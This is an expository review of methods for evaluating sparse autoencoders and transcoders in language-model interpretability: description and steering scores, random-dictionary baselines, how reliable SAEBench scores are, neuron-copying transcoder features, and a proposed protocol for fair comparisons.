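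SAEs with higher description scores tended to steer better, but the relationship was weak, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the two scores put about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and roughly zero or negative among the densest. Description scores therefore give some information about how well an SAE steers, but not enough to replace a steering test.

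Wang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the relationship disappears for the features that steer best. Steering improved considerably when they selected features whose amplification strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. The correlation between an SAE's description score and its percentage improvement in steering was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A percentage improvement measures how much selection raises an SAE's steering score, not how well the SAE steers. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4, both improve by 100%, but the second steers twice as well. The description score could predict this difference in steering scores perfectly and have no correlation with the percentage improvement. The weak positive correlation across all 90 SAEs is therefore the safer result to rely on.

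### SAEs with random weights

Scoring a dictionary that has learned little or nothing shows how much of a trained dictionary's score comes from training. Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained an SAE on it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and randomises the SAE. Hoang and colleagues describe the comparison SAEs as having encoders and decoders frozen at random values. According to Chanin's summary, such baselines matched trained SAEs on description scores, classifying text from a few features, and causal editing.

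Part of the explanation may be that a network gives similar activations to similar texts, so the texts furthest along a random direction may have something in common that a language model can describe. Whatever the reason, 50% is too low a standard for a description score, and researchers should compare the score with that of a random dictionary on the same network.

Each inductive bias also needs its own baseline. For example, a new penalty that makes every feature fire on fewer tokens might make random features easier to describe, as well as trained ones. If so, a higher score for the trained features wouldn't show that training had found better features.

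### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin checked whether SAEBench's tests give consistent scores. He ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. He then used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two single scores have to be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
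| Classifying texts from five features, using 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is male, and check whether removing the features linked to gender reduces the bias. In targeted probe perturbation, they remove the features that matter most to one classifier and check whether its performance drops more than that of related classifiers. With 50 features, the smallest reliable difference in score is almost as large as the score itself.

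Chanin also found that both tests can rank SAEs backwards. With 500 features removed, the scores fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE looked better than a fully trained one. On artificial data with known features, he built a perfect dictionary with exactly the right strengths. It scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal with ten features.

Classifying texts from a few features was a more reliable test. On the artificial data, classification scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones, as long as the SAE was large enough to be expected to contain at least some of the task's features. But with 16 features and the simplest tasks, nearly every SAE scored above 99%, even though their average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can therefore identify a bad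 SAE but may not distinguish a fairly good one from a much better one. Chanin couldn't check description scores this way because the artificial features have no meaning to describe.

Results also vary between training runs. Chanin trained four kinds of Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. The differences between the four were clearly larger than chance on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different kind scored best with each seed. A paper that uses one run of each method could easily report an improvement that another run would reverse.

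### A language model with known parts

Artificial data provides a correct answer but isn't language. Korznikov and colleagues combine the two by training a small language model whose structure matches what sparse dictionaries look for. Their Sparse Transformer has five layers and learned from simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active, so its output is exactly

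$$y = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad |S| = 8$$

where S is the set of active neurons, a_i is a neuron's strength and v_i is the vector it adds. The neurons had an average description score of 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss, so they are mostly understandable as well as known.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same MLP, both with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. To measure how well each recovered the true vectors, they took the closest learned vector r_j to each true one and averaged the similarities:

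$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(v_i, r_j)$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. Chance would give about 0.24, which is how similar the closest of 8,192 vectors would be if all the vectors were spread evenly at random through the model's 256 dimensions. The SAE therefore recovered something, but much less than the transcoder, even though its decoder had room for every true vector.

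The transcoder has an advantage over the SAE because it sees the MLP's input, which determines the active neurons, while the SAE has to infer them from the output. The transcoder can also copy the MLP's formula exactly, but its advantage doesn't require this, because it still outperformed the SAE when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features or used other kinds of sparsity. This supports the idea that matching a layer's computation is a better inductive bias than reconstructing its output, at least when the computation is sparse.

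An ordinary language model may not have this structure. Korznikov and colleagues forced the neurons to be sparse, and the small model has few abstract concepts to represent. A method that fails on this model has a serious problem, but one that succeeds might still fail on a network whose features don't correspond to single neurons.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Ordinary networks also have known parts, namely their neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these neurons with the features of 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

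In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model tested, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the largest, they made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of activations. Much of what these transcoders contribute in late layers is therefore already available in the original neurons.

Neuron features were also much more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that had a close match in a run with another seed.

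| Dictionary size | Features with a match | Neuron features | Neuron features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, about 94% of neuron features had a match, compared with about 9% of other features. In the largest, the figures were about 91% and 1%. About half of the matched features in the largest dictionary were not neuron features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski overstate the result when they say that only neuron features recur across seeds.

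A transcoder could therefore do well on tests of reproducibility largely by copying neurons. This isn't a fault if the neurons are what the network uses, but it means that transcoders need to be compared with the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction for their combined output. The result matched the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

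The transcoders did find some concepts that the neurons lacked. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the best neurons scored an average of 0.988 at detecting the right phrase, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that activated each selected neuron most strongly, the neuron almost never fired on the phrase, while transcoder features did so for 75.6% of phrases. High classification accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a feature represents a concept, because a neuron can respond more to texts containing a phrase than to the other texts in a test, yet respond most strongly to something else.

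### A protocol for comparing two biases

Suppose a researcher has two kinds of SAE, A and B, for the same layer and wants to know whether B's inductive bias makes features more meaningful. A fair comparison could go as follows.

1. **Match one measure of fidelity.** Train each kind at several levels of sparsity and choose settings with the same KL divergence on new text. Report L0, variance explained and the CE loss increase as well, because these will usually differ. If another match is equally reasonable, repeat the comparison with it, because the choice can change the result, as it did for Braun and colleagues' description scores.
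2. **Train five seeds of each kind.** Treat each training run as one observation, however many features it contains.
3. **Add baselines.** Score a random dictionary with the same size and L0 for each kind, and the network's own neurons.
4. **Test descriptions and sensitivity.** Draw features at random, use texts from the whole range of activations, and include texts that nearly fit.
5. **Run a causal test that neither method trained on.** Take new texts on which a feature is active. Remove that feature, then separately remove another active feature of similar strength. Show a judge the description and both changes in the next-token probabilities, and have the judge decide which change belongs to the description. Guessing is right half the time. The effect can differ from text to text without counting against the feature.

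Measuring fidelity can't replace the later steps. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use an SAE's reconstructions on held-out text to calculate an upper bound on the original network's loss. They count the bound as informative if it is lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability, which is a low standard, and they explicitly leave aside whether the features are interpretable.

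With five runs of each kind and a standard deviation of s between seeds, a difference in averages is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

$$2.31 \times s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 1.46\,s$$

The following results are hypothetical.

| Measure | A | B | Standard deviation between seeds | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
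| Description score of a random dictionary | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.044 |
| Correct causal judgements | 63% | 62% | 3 points | 4.4 points |

B has the better description score, and the difference is too large to be explained by variation between seeds. But B's random dictionary improved by even more, so the higher score is no evidence that B learned more interpretable features. The descriptions predict the effects of removing features about equally well for both, while A's features fire more reliably on similar text. A is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to monitor the network for a known kind of message.
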